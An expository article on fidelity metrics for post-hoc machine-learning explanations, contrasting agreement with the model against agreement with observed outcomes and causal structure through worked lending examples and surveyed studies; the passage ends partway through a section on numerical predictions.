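# Data-grounded and model-level fidelity in evaluating post-hoc explanations

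## Models, data and explanations: basic terms and an example

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model, produced by a separate method after training. Lenders, doctors and scientists want these explanations because the models that predict best are often too complicated to understand directly. A deep neural network can have millions of learned parameters, and a person learns almost nothing by inspecting them one by one. Explanations can be wrong, so researchers have devised many ways to score them, often under the name "fidelity". A score's meaning depends on whether it compares the explanation with the model or with the data that the model learned to predict, and an explanation can do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

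### The target model and the process behind the data

Most of these models come from supervised learning. A training algorithm receives pairs of inputs and outcomes, such as the details of past borrowers and the amount the lender lost on each loan. It searches a family of functions for the one whose predictions have the smallest average error on the recorded outcomes, using a chosen measure of error such as the squared difference. The resulting function, written f, is the *target model* that a post-hoc explanation is supposed to explain.

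The *data-generating process* is whatever in the world produces the inputs X and the outcomes Y. In lending, it includes people borrowing, moving house, losing jobs and missing payments. The lender has only a finite set of records from this process, and the training algorithm uses them only to reduce prediction error. The model f can therefore use a feature that predicts the outcome whether or not that feature helps cause it.

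Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, recounts a well-known medical case. Researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it gave patients with asthma a low risk. Asthmatics with pneumonia are in great danger, so doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care, where the extra attention lowered their death rate. The model had correctly learned the pattern in the records. It is correct to say that asthma lowers the model's predicted risk, but concluding that asthmatics need less care mistakes a fact about the model for a fact about the disease.

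### Surrogates and feature attributions

A *surrogate*, written g, is a simpler model, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula, fitted to imitate the outputs of f. A *feature attribution* gives each input feature, such as income or age, a number for its contribution to an output. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points to a difference between these forms that determines how researchers can score them. A surrogate makes its own predictions, which researchers can compare with the outputs of f or with real outcomes. Attributions don't predict anything by themselves, so researchers usually test them indirectly, by altering the features with the largest numbers and checking whether the model's output changes.

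*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations, lists explanations by example, by concept and in ordinary language, as well as attributions. It found attributions to be the most studied kind, with two methods, LIME and SHAP, appearing repeatedly.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). To explain one prediction, LIME generates many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a text at random, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear surrogate with only a few non-zero weights to the model's outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily, and presents the weights as the explanation. LIME thus produces both a surrogate and an attribution, and it does not use recorded outcomes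 to fit either.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. The method starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the feature values one at a time, and credits each feature with the change in the expected output when its value is revealed. This change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders. The results are Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. They add up to the difference between the prediction for this input and the average prediction.

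SHAP requires an estimate of what the model would output when only part of the input is known. Lundberg and Lee define this output as an expectation given the known features, but they allow an approximation that treats features as independent to simplify the computation. When features are correlated, the approximation can change the result, and it later became the centre of a dispute about what attributions should describe.

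### What "fidelity" usually means

"Fidelity" without a qualifier usually means agreement with the model. Ribeiro and colleagues asked that an explanation have "local fidelity", meaning that it must correspond to how the model behaves near the input being explained. A recent review, *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), defines fidelity as how well an explanation approximates the black-box model's predictions. Dembinsky and colleagues define it as the degree to which an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note that the literature uses "fidelity" and "faithfulness" as synonyms, and they take both to require an accurate representation of the model's behaviour. However, Subhash and colleagues found papers using one term for different properties and different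 terms for the same property.

*Model-level fidelity* is the unambiguous name for agreement between an explanation and the target model f, whether or not the model is right. A perfectly faithful surrogate therefore makes the same mistakes as f. Burger (2026) concludes in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* that fidelity and real-world accuracy need to be assessed separately.

Some authors think the usual meaning of fidelity leaves a question open. Everyone agrees that explanations must be faithful, Watson writes, "but to what exactly?" He imagines a patient, Jack, whom a highly accurate model diagnoses with a rare disease although he has no symptoms. When Jack asks why, he may want to know what in the model's training and parameters led to this output, or what in his body makes the diagnosis true. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe the same choice in *True to the Model or True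 to the Data?* and argue that the answer depends on the use. A rejected loan applicant needs to know about the particular model the bank runs, while a biologist looking for the genes behind a response to a drug cares much more about the biology than about any one model.

Agreement with the data has no settled name. "Data-grounded fidelity" is a convenient one, but it is not a standardised term, and "data-grounded" already has other uses. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), for instance, it describes machine-written explanations of Formula 1 race strategy whose claims a program can check against timing records. *Data-grounded fidelity*, in the sense needed for post-hoc explanations, is agreement between an explanation and the data, and it covers two things that are easy to run together:

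- *Outcome agreement* is how well an explanation that makes predictions matches observed outcomes. For a surrogate this is simply its accuracy.
- *Structure agreement* is how well the relations stated in an explanation match those in the data-generating process, such as which features affect the outcome and in which direction.

A surrogate can have good outcome agreement but poor structure agreement if it predicts from a feature that only correlates with the real cause. The target model can do the same, so even when the model is accurate and the explanation is faithful to it, the model may not work the way the phenomenon does. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes this point about scientific uses of machine learning.

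### The two choices behind a score

Computing a fidelity score requires choosing a *reference* and an *evaluation distribution*. The reference is what the explanation should agree with. It can be the model's outputs, the observed outcomes, or the structure of the data-generating process, if known. The evaluation distribution is the distribution of inputs on which agreement is measured. These inputs can be real records, ideally held out from training, or synthetic ones.

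Burger defines fidelity with respect to an evaluation distribution, which is kept separate from the distribution of inputs used to fit the surrogate because the two may differ. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote a varied set of existing metrics in a common form, giving each a distribution of comparisons, a rule for judging each comparison and a rule for combining the judgements. A fidelity score reported without its evaluation distribution is therefore incomplete, even when the reference is clear.

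A test can use real inputs without checking the surrogate against real outcomes. Suppose an analyst runs both the surrogate and the target model on a thousand real loan applications and counts how often they agree. This measures model-level fidelity, because the calculation does not use the recorded losses. To measure outcome agreement, the analyst would have to compare the surrogate's outputs with what actually happened to those loans, instead of with the target model's outputs.

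That replacement can change the score substantially. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network. Eshbaugh measured agreement with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a predictor no better than always guessing the mean. The surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's outputs and 0.67 against the real costs, and only the second figure measures how well it predicts costs.

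Known structure is harder to obtain because, for most real datasets, nobody knows independently what produces the outcomes. Researchers address this by building part of the process themselves. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and defined a simulated drug response as the sum of those 40 genes' expression values plus noise. They could then count how many of the 40 an attribution method ranked near the top. Other researchers generate the inputs as well. The table lists one familiar measure for each workable combination.

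| Reference | Real records | Generated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs | Average loss between surrogate and model over a set of recorded inputs, as defined by Subhash and colleagues | The proximity-weighted squared error that Ribeiro and colleagues use in LIME |
| Observed outcomes | The surrogate's R² against recorded outcomes, as in Eshbaugh | None: an invented input has no observed outcome |
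| Known structure of the data | Number of true causal genes recovered in a ranking, as in Chen and colleagues | Precision of the top-ranked features on a synthetic dataset, one of the ground-truth tests that Dembinsky and colleagues catalogue |

Only the top row measures model-level fidelity, and it does so in both columns. The empty cell matters in practice because methods such as LIME query the model at inputs that no one has recorded. The model returns an output for any of these inputs, but there is no observed outcome to compare with the explanation. The explanation can therefore be checked only against the model there, unless a researcher has written down the process that generates the data and can simulate it.

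### Debt, postcode and loan losses

An artificial example makes it possible to work out these comparisons exactly. A lender holds two numbers about each applicant. X₁ is the applicant's debt and X₂ is an index of the applicant's postcode, higher for areas where people tend to owe more. Both are standardised, so each has mean 0 and variance 1. They are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9. The lender's loss on the loan is

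Y = X₁ + ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 0.25, independent of both features. The equation is a causal claim as well as a statistical one: debt produces losses, and postcode has no effect on them.

The target model uses only the postcode:

f(x) = 0.9x₂.

The model's coefficient is 0.9 because X₁ and X₂ are standardised Gaussian variables with correlation 0.9, which gives E[X₁ | X₂ = x₂] = 0.9x₂. The noise averages to zero, so 0.9x₂ is also the expected loss for an applicant when the lender knows only the postcode. No other function of postcode alone has a smaller expected squared error. A lender could innocently arrive at this model, a sensible predictor that uses the wrong feature, by training on old records that lacked debt figures.

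Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, and f is simple enough to serve as its own explanation. This makes it a useful example here, because we can see directly that the correct description of the model differs from the correct description of the process.

The statement "the model relies on postcode alone" is true of the model. If an applicant moves to an area one unit lower on the index and keeps the same debt, the predicted loss falls by 0.9. But it is false as a description of where losses come from, because the move does not change the expected loss. "Debt drives losses" is true of the losses but not of the model's predictions. If an applicant pays off one unit of debt without moving, the expected loss falls by one unit and the prediction does not change.

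The weaker statement "postcode predicts losses" holds for both. In the lender's records, losses rise by an average of 0.9 for each unit of the postcode index, but this association disappears among applicants with equal debts. An explanation that credits postcode can therefore have fair outcome agreement while getting the structure wrong.

Which description somebody needs depends on what they will use it for. In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues read the law as requiring reasons that reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. If this lender's notice cited the applicant's debt, it would identify the real source of losses but misstate why the model produced a high score. A risk manager who wants fewer bad loans needs to know the source of losses, and would learn little from an explanation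 based on postcodes.

The correlation of 0.9 also means that debt and postcode index differ by more than two units in fewer than one applicant in 100,000. If a program drew the two numbers independently from the same bell curves, about 16% of its invented applicants would have a gap that large. An applicant with such a gap is an *off-support input*, one that the data-generating process never or almost never produces, but the formula for f still gives a prediction for it.

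## How agreement with the model is defined and measured

Researchers began scoring explanations against models about two decades before LIME, in work on *rule extraction*, which turns a trained neural network into if-then rules that a person can read. For a tiny network the rules can be exact. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives an example with five yes-or-no inputs that three short rules describe completely. But n such inputs allow 3ⁿ possible rules, because each input can appear in a rule as true, as false or not at all. With 20 inputs there are already about 3.5 billion. For larger networks, researchers usually had to accept rules that only approximated the network, and they needed to measure how close the approximation was.

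In a 1995 survey, Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle proposed four criteria for rules extracted from neural networks. *Accuracy* is how well the rules classify new cases, and *fidelity* is how well they reproduce the network's behaviour, so agreement with the outcomes and agreement with the network were already separate criteria. *Consistency* means that networks from separate training sessions yield rules that classify new cases the same way, and *comprehensibility* depends on the number and length of the rules.

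### Scoring a surrogate by its outputs

Trepan, an algorithm Craven developed with Jude Shavlik, builds a decision tree from a network's outputs. It starts with a single leaf. At each leaf, it generates inputs that satisfy the conditions leading there and imitate the distribution of the training data, then runs the network on them. It then looks for the test that best separates the network's classifications. It always expands the leaf with the largest expected gain in fidelity.

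Craven measured fidelity as the percentage of test examples that the tree and the network classify the same way. These were real examples that Trepan had not used, which keeps the estimate unbiased and weights each kind of input by how often it occurs. Average fidelity on six tasks ranged from 89.1% to 96.8%. In diagnosing telephone-line faults, one of the six tasks, the networks were right in only 65.3% of cases, but the trees matched the networks' classifications in 89.3%.

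Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, define this measure both as a share of a fixed set of examples and as a probability:

Fidelity(g, f) = P( g(X) = f(X) ), with X drawn from a distribution D.

The probability version lets an analyst use a standard argument from learning theory to calculate how many queries to the model are enough. If g disagrees with f on more than 5% of D, the chance that they agree on all of m independent draws from D is below 0.95ᵐ. If the analyst picks g from a million possible trees, 360 draws are enough to be 99% certain that every tree matching f on every draw has a fidelity of at least 95%. The guarantee holds only for inputs drawn from D.

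A high share of matching cases can mean little. If a lender's model approves 95% of applicants, a rule that approves everyone agrees with it 95% of the time but is useless for explaining refusals. The share can also be misleadingly low. Craven used Trepan to extract a decision tree from a network that predicted daily changes in the dollar-mark exchange rate, and measured how often the tree matched the network's "up" or "down". Agreement stayed near 80% regardless of the tree's size. Yet trading on the tree's predictions over the test period produced gains and losses that closely tracked those from trading on the network's predictions. Craven attributes the low agreement to the many network predictions close to zero, where a trivial difference changes "up" to "down", and reports that the tree did better on large movements.

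When outputs are numbers, an analyst can avoid this problem by comparing them directly. The average squared difference does this, and dividing it by the variance of the model's outputs gives R²:

R²(g, f) = 1 − E[(f(X) − g(X))²] / Var(f(X)).

Both treat the surrogate as claiming that its outputs are close to the model's on average over D. LIME makes a narrower claim, about the neighbourhood of one input x. If πₓ(z) is the weight it gives to an altered copy z, its loss is

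L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z))².

LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimises this loss plus a complexity penalty Ω(g), as described in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*. A low loss is evidence that f behaves like g close to x, but not that it does so further away. The user also has to choose how quickly the weights shrink with distance.

Even an explanation that fits the model well locally may not tell users what they want to know. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) contrast squared-error fidelity with what they call *relevance error*. Suppose an explanation attributes an approved loan to an income of at least 65,000 and debt payments of at most 30% of income. Its relevance error is the probability that the model refuses a random applicant who meets both conditions. If that probability is 2%, the two conditions almost guarantee approval. They extend the idea to linear explanations by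 measuring how far the model's outputs differ from f(x) on inputs to which the explanation gives the same value as it gives x.

Koriche and colleagues require their linear explanations to reproduce f(x) exactly at the input being explained. LIME doesn't, which sometimes gave it a lower fidelity error in their experiments, but it did worse on relevance throughout. They also prove that, for an explanation that meets their requirement and uses k features, relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ times fidelity error, where σ sets how tightly the test inputs cluster around x. With five features, the factor is 32 for a uniform distribution and about 1.3 when σ is 3. A small fidelity error is therefore much better evidence of relevance when the test inputs are close to x.

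### Matching outputs for different reasons

Two functions can produce similar outputs from different features. The lender's model in the earlier example, f(x) = 0.9x₂, uses only the postcode index. Suppose an analyst who has the applicants' debts but not their postcodes fits a surrogate to the model's outputs. The best surrogate is g(x) = 0.81x₁, because the postcode index rises by an average of 0.9 for each unit of debt, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Its R² against f is 0.81. If the lender refuses everyone with an above-average predicted loss, f and g give the same decision for about 86% of applicants. Both scores are fairly high, even though g explains every prediction by debt, which f does not use.

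The missing property is similarity in how the two models justify their predictions, which an online catalogue of evaluation methods hosted by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, calls *internal fidelity*. One way to measure it is to run an attribution method such as SHAP on both models and count how many of the top-ranked features they share. If the method attributes f's predictions to postcode and g's to debt, the overlap is zero. Another way is to compare counterfactuals, the altered inputs that would change each model's decision. Either check relies on a second post-hoc explanation and inherits its flaws.

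*Internal* can also mean something stricter than using the same features. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates *behavioural* faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from *explanatory* faithfulness, where each step of the explanation matches the model's internal mechanisms. Two programs can sort a list by different procedures and return the same result every time, so agreement on every possible input does not establish explanatory faithfulness. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines fidelity in this stricter sense, as agreement with the mechanisms the model used to reach its prediction. By that definition, a surrogate's R² is at best indirect evidence of fidelity.

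### Scoring attributions and selected features

According to *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2022), surrogate fidelity influenced the indirect tests that researchers later devised for attributions.

*Infidelity*, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats an attribution as a forecast of how the output will respond to a change in the input. Let φ be the list of attributions and I a random perturbation, the amount subtracted from each feature. Then

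Infidelity(φ) = E[ ( φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )² ].

The product φ·I is the fall in output that the attribution predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. Lower scores are better. For the lender's model, the attribution (0, 0.9), which assigns 0 to debt and 0.9 to postcode, has zero infidelity under every perturbation. The attribution (1, 0) correctly describes where losses come from, but its infidelity is 1.81v when I changes the two features independently, each with mean 0 and variance v.

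That result also means that anyone can make the bad attribution look nearly perfect by choosing tiny perturbations. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) therefore divides infidelity by the variance of the perturbations, which gives 1.81 here for any v. The same paper points out that several standard metrics score only an attribution's ranking of the features, so an attribution whose values are all ten times too large would score as well as the correct one.

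Other metrics apply to a *rationale*, a set R of features that an explanation singles out as important without giving them numbers. DeYoung and colleagues (2020) proposed two for text classifiers, where R is a set of words and s is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class:

Sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(only the words in R)

Comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x without the words in R).

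Confusingly, a low sufficiency score is good, because it means the chosen words alone support the prediction almost as well as the full text. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means removing those words weakens the prediction. The two scores can disagree when a text is redundant. Suppose a film review contains both "awful" and "terrible", and a model gives the class "negative" a probability of 0.95 if either word is present and 0.5 if neither is. The rationale "awful" has a perfect sufficiency score of 0. Its comprehensiveness score is also 0, the worst possible for this model, because "terrible" still supports the prediction when "awful" is removed.

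*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists a much weaker check, which tests only whether the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at x and its output at a baseline input. SHAP values add up to such a difference by construction, so they pass automatically. An attribution that assigns the whole difference to the wrong feature also passes.

### A common form for the metrics

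Shanklin and colleagues built their three-part form to show exactly where such metrics differ. It applies to attributions and rationales for a single prediction. An evaluator first chooses a distribution ν of comparisons, each of which supplies an altered input x′ to set beside the original x. Next comes an assessment rule ℓ, which uses the model's scores s(x) and s(x′) to judge how well the explanation did on that comparison. Finally, an aggregation rule A turns all the judgements into one number:

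Faithfulness(e) = A[ ℓ(ω) ], with each comparison ω drawn from ν.

Infidelity fits this form. Each comparison uses a random perturbation I, which gives the altered input x′ = x − I. The assessment is −(s(x) − s(x′) − φ·(x − x′))², negated so that higher values are better, and the aggregation rule is the average.

Comprehensiveness is a single difference, s(x) − s(x′), where x′ is the input x without the rationale. Because the rationale determines x′, comprehensiveness tests different rationales on different altered inputs. Infidelity uses the explanation only to judge the result, so it tests different attributions on the same altered inputs.

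Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight metrics this way and sorted them into three groups. The first group measures whether the attribution's numbers match or track changes in the score. The second tests whether the score changes a lot when the important features are disturbed. The third tests whether the score is high when the important features are kept, or unchanged when the others are disturbed.

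They also constructed a model for which these differences reverse the rankings. It has four features, each present or absent, and its score is 20 when all four are present. Removing only feature 1 lowers the score by 12, only feature 2 by 3, only feature 3 by 2, and only feature 4 by 1. When only two features are present, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 5 for features 1 and 4, and 6 for features 3 and 4. Infidelity is calculated here by removing one feature at a time, and the rationale is always the two features with the largest attributions.

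| Attributions to features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A gives the exact effect of removing each feature, so it ranks first on infidelity, but it ranks last on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Features 1 and 2 matter most when the rest of the input is in place, but on their own they support almost none of the score. B ranks first on sufficiency and C ranks first on comprehensiveness, so a developer could make any of the three explanations come first by choosing which published metric to use.

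### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues tested whether a real use of explanations, US credit-refusal notices, would determine the right metric. The official interpretation of the rules requires the reasons to describe the factors "actually considered or scored", so the reasons should be compared with the model, but it leaves open how to decide which reasons are the principal ones.

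Shanklin and colleagues use the example of a procedure that Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed in 2022. It groups related features into factors that a notice to a refused applicant can name, such as credit history. It then takes an approved profile, switches its factors to the applicant's values one by one, and averages each factor's effect on the predicted log-odds of default over all possible orders. The notice names the factors with the largest averages. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure picks the notice that scores highest on a particular faithfulness metric. The metric replaces random sets of the applicant's factors with the approved values, and calculates the correlation between the fall in the log-odds and the share of the notice's factors that each set contains.

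This form of the procedure makes two choices explicit. The first is which approved profile to compare the applicant with. Shanklin and colleagues argue for one close to the cut-off for approval, since the notice explains why the applicant was refused instead of approved and should show where the application fell short. One of the methods suggested in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score. The procedure allows such a profile, but Nair and colleagues illustrated the procedure with a much stronger one, at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor.

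The other choice, how to treat factors that act together, is harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The procedure splits the joint effect, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's use of credit, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

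Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would get credit. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting justifies some choices and leaves others open. That seems right, and it matters for audits because two lenders could both follow the rule about factors "actually scored" and still send different reasons to the same applicant.

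### Testing the metrics on models with known explanations

When metrics disagree, researchers need explanations of known quality to find out which metric, if any, is at fault. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines the *diagnosticity* of a metric as the probability that it prefers explanation u to explanation v, given that u is more faithful. The study obtains pairs with a known order by matching faithful explanations with random ones, which makes the test fairly easy.

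Transparent models allow a more demanding test. The catalogue at DFKI describes how to check an explanation method on a model whose reasoning is known. If the model uses only a few features, researchers can count how many of them the explanation finds. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested the metrics instead, by checking whether they gave a perfect score to an explanation the researchers considered perfect.

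The study used decision trees trained on 50,000 artificial images to predict a number calculated from how many circles, squares and crosses each image contained. The explanation for an image was the set of pixels the tree tested to reach its prediction. The study computed four metrics on 2,000 further images, first with black backgrounds and then, using a new tree, with textured backgrounds.

| Metric | Score expected for a perfect explanation | Mean, black backgrounds | Mean, textured backgrounds |
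|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | About 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that existing metrics were too unreliable for real use. They attributed the worse results on textured backgrounds to the unrealistic images created when a metric blanks out pixels. Region perturbation was an exception, as its results barely changed.

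The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one Miró-Nicolau and colleagues drew, because the explanation was not perfect in the sense that the metrics measure. The path through the tree shows *which* pixels the tree used, but they used impurity, a measure of how mixed the training cases are at each split, to decide how much each pixel mattered. Impurity depends on the training data and need not match how much the tree's output moves when a pixel changes, which is what infidelity compares with the attribution. Region perturbation is an average fall in the output, so there is no reason for it to equal 1 for a correct explanation.

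Infidelity is also harder to interpret for tree models, because their outputs change in steps. Suppose a model predicts a loss of 5 when debt is above 1 and a loss of 0 otherwise, and an applicant has a debt of 3. Lowering the debt by 1 changes nothing, while lowering it by 2.5 lowers the prediction by 5. No single attribution for debt predicts both changes correctly. If the two perturbations are equally likely, the best possible attribution has an infidelity of about 1.7. A score above zero can therefore mean that one number per feature is too simple to describe the model, even when the metric works as intended.

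Later benchmarks match the known answer to the test more carefully. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides models and datasets with known attributions, found by setting inputs to a baseline value, usually zero. It normally scores explanation methods by their squared error against these attributions. This removes the mismatch but assumes that a feature's importance is the effect of setting it to the baseline. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) requires a benchmark to leave the model's function unchanged, avoid shifting the distribution of inputs, supply correct attributions to check against, and use a metric that responds when an attribution changes.

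Metrics can also fail when the right answer is not in dispute. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, reports that Poppi and colleagues built a deliberately absurd attribution method for image classifiers, Fake-CAM, which outscored leading methods on existing metrics. This is stronger evidence against the metrics than the decision-tree result, because no reasonable account of faithfulness would rank Fake-CAM first.

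### Whether "model-level fidelity" is one quantity

Shanklin and colleagues favour the explanation that metrics disagree because they share an incomplete requirement for faithfulness and fill it in differently. For example, the attribution "12, 3, 2, 1" could be read as describing the size of each feature's effect, the order of the features, or only which two matter most. An evaluator has to choose one of these readings before checking whether the attribution is accurate. Two other possible explanations are that the metrics measure the same thing imperfectly, or that they rest on rival ideas of what faithfulness is.

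Shanklin and colleagues' four-feature model is good evidence against the thermometer view, because the rankings conflict even though every score is computed exactly. Their case against rival ideas is weaker. The three-part form includes only metrics that evaluate an explanation using the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, so those metrics necessarily share that standard. Explanatory faithfulness falls outside the form because it depends on the steps inside the model. They limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales.

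Work on language models supports the same conclusion. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) examines metrics for the reasoning that models write before answering, and studies whether training a model to improve on one metric also improves its results on others. It finds that current metrics capture different notions of faithfulness, and recommends standards that specify what each metric measures rather than a search for a universal score.

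"Model-level fidelity" therefore covers several quantities. All of them compare an explanation with the model, but they differ in what the explanation is taken to claim and in the inputs used to check that claim. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes some of these choices in its definition, under which an attribution is faithful to a model only relative to a set of interventions and a tolerance. The attribution must predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs they create. Under the first condition, an attribution of zero to debt in the stepped model above is exactly right for the applicant with a debt of 3, as long as the interventions lower the debt by less than 2. If they can lower it by more, the same attribution misses the feature that decides the prediction.

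## Agreement with the model versus agreement with observed outcomes

A surrogate makes predictions, so an analyst can use the same formula to score it against the model's outputs and against recorded outcomes. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle included both fidelity and accuracy in their criteria for extracted rules, and many researchers tried to raise both at once. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that this is often impossible.

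### Zhou's dilemma

Zhou writes h(x) for the correct class of an input x. If f is the neural network and g is the set of rules extracted from it, the two criteria are

Fidelity(g) = 1 − P( g(X) ≠ f(X) )

Accuracy(g) = 1 − P( g(X) ≠ h(X) ).

The criteria conflict wherever f(x) differs from h(x). Suppose the network misclassifies a new test case, and the analyst can still adjust the rules for it. If the rules copy the network's answer, they lose accuracy, and if they give the correct answer, they lose fidelity. One of these losses is unavoidable, and with three or more classes the rules can incur both by choosing a class that is neither the network's answer nor the correct one.

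Zhou and colleagues had encountered this problem with an algorithm they published in 2003. One configuration produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, another produced rules with moderate fidelity and high accuracy, and the standard criteria gave no reason to prefer either. Several other researchers had found that extracted rules classified new cases better than the networks they came from. Raising the fidelity of such rules to 100% would lower their accuracy to the network's.

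Zhou proposes choosing the criterion according to the goal. In rule extraction *using* neural networks, the goal is an accurate model that people can read. The network is only a tool for producing that model, so fidelity should play no part in the evaluation. In rule extraction *for* neural networks, the goal is to understand a particular network, so accuracy should play no part. Zhou argues that rules more accurate than the network are undesirable in this case because they cannot show how the network works.

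Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, adapted Zhou's argument to modern explanation methods, replacing Zhou's count of mismatches with the average of any loss function so that it also covers numerical outputs. Bewley calls a surrogate that generalises better than the model "an actively bad result" when the goal is to explain the model, because it may obscure the model's limitations. Bewley sees no coherent halfway point between matching the model and matching observed outcomes.

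Bewley was mainly interested in agents, programs that take a series of actions in a changing environment. There is usually no list of correct actions for an agent, so researchers measure performance by results. Bewley and colleagues had fitted decision trees to imitate several car-driving programs. The largest trees imitated these programs with over 99.9% accuracy on unseen test data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Small departures from the original program can add up, because each action affects which situations come next.

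### How far accuracy and fidelity can differ

For two classes, it is possible to work out exactly how much a fidelity score reveals about accuracy. Let a be the model's accuracy, F the surrogate's fidelity and s the surrogate's accuracy, all measured on the same cases. The surrogate and the model disagree in a share 1 − F of cases, and in each disagreement exactly one of them is right. Let q be the share of all cases where they disagree and the surrogate is right, and p the share where they disagree and the model is right. Then

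p + q = 1 − F  and  s = a − p + q.

The surrogate is most accurate when as many disagreements as possible fall on the model's errors. If there are no more disagreements than errors, every disagreement can correct an error, and s = a + (1 − F). If there are more, the surrogate can correct all the errors, but the remaining a − F disagreements replace right answers with wrong ones, so s = 1 − (a − F). The surrogate is least accurate when as many disagreements as possible fall on the model's correct answers. Working through the same two possibilities for that case gives the full result:

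|a + F − 1| ≤ s ≤ 1 − |a − F|.

If a model is right in 90 of 100 cases and the surrogate agrees with it in 95, the surrogate's accuracy is between 85% and 95%. It is 85% if all five disagreements fall on cases the model got right, and 95% if all five fall on the model's errors. If the disagreements were unrelated to the model's errors, the expected accuracy would be 86%, because on average nine in ten disagreements would replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The surrogate is more accurate than the model only if more than half of its disagreements fall on the 10 cases the model gets wrong.

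The limits also allow a less faithful surrogate to be more accurate. With the same model, a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.90 could be right in all 100 cases if its ten disagreements were on the model's ten errors. The surrogate's accuracy must be 90% if it has perfect fidelity to this model and 10% if it has zero fidelity, but it can vary at any fidelity in between.

With more than two classes, the upper limit is unchanged. The lower limit becomes a + F − 1, or zero if that is negative, because the model and the surrogate can both be wrong when they disagree. The trees that Trepan extracted for telephone-line faults had 89.3% fidelity to networks that were right in 65.3% of cases. Based on those two figures alone, the trees' accuracy could be anywhere from 54.6% to 76%.

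The two-class limits still hold if F and s are swapped, which exposes a flaw in one common way of measuring fidelity. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, treat fidelity and generalizability as separate properties of an explanation. For a surrogate, generalizability amounts to performance on test data. But they report that existing work mainly judged a surrogate's fidelity by the difference in predictive performance between the surrogate and the model. If both are right in 70% of cases, the difference is zero, yet the surrogate's fidelity could be as low as 0.40, because the two might never be wrong on the same case.

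### The same conflict with numerical predictions

When the outputs are numbers, the surrogate's squared error against outcomes splits into three parts:

E(Y − g)² = E(Y − f)² + E(f − g)² + 2E[(Y − f)(f − g)].

The first part is the model's error, and the second is the surrogate's error against the model. The last part, the cross term, is negative when the surrogate's departures from the model tend to be towards the outcomes, and positive when they tend to be away from them.

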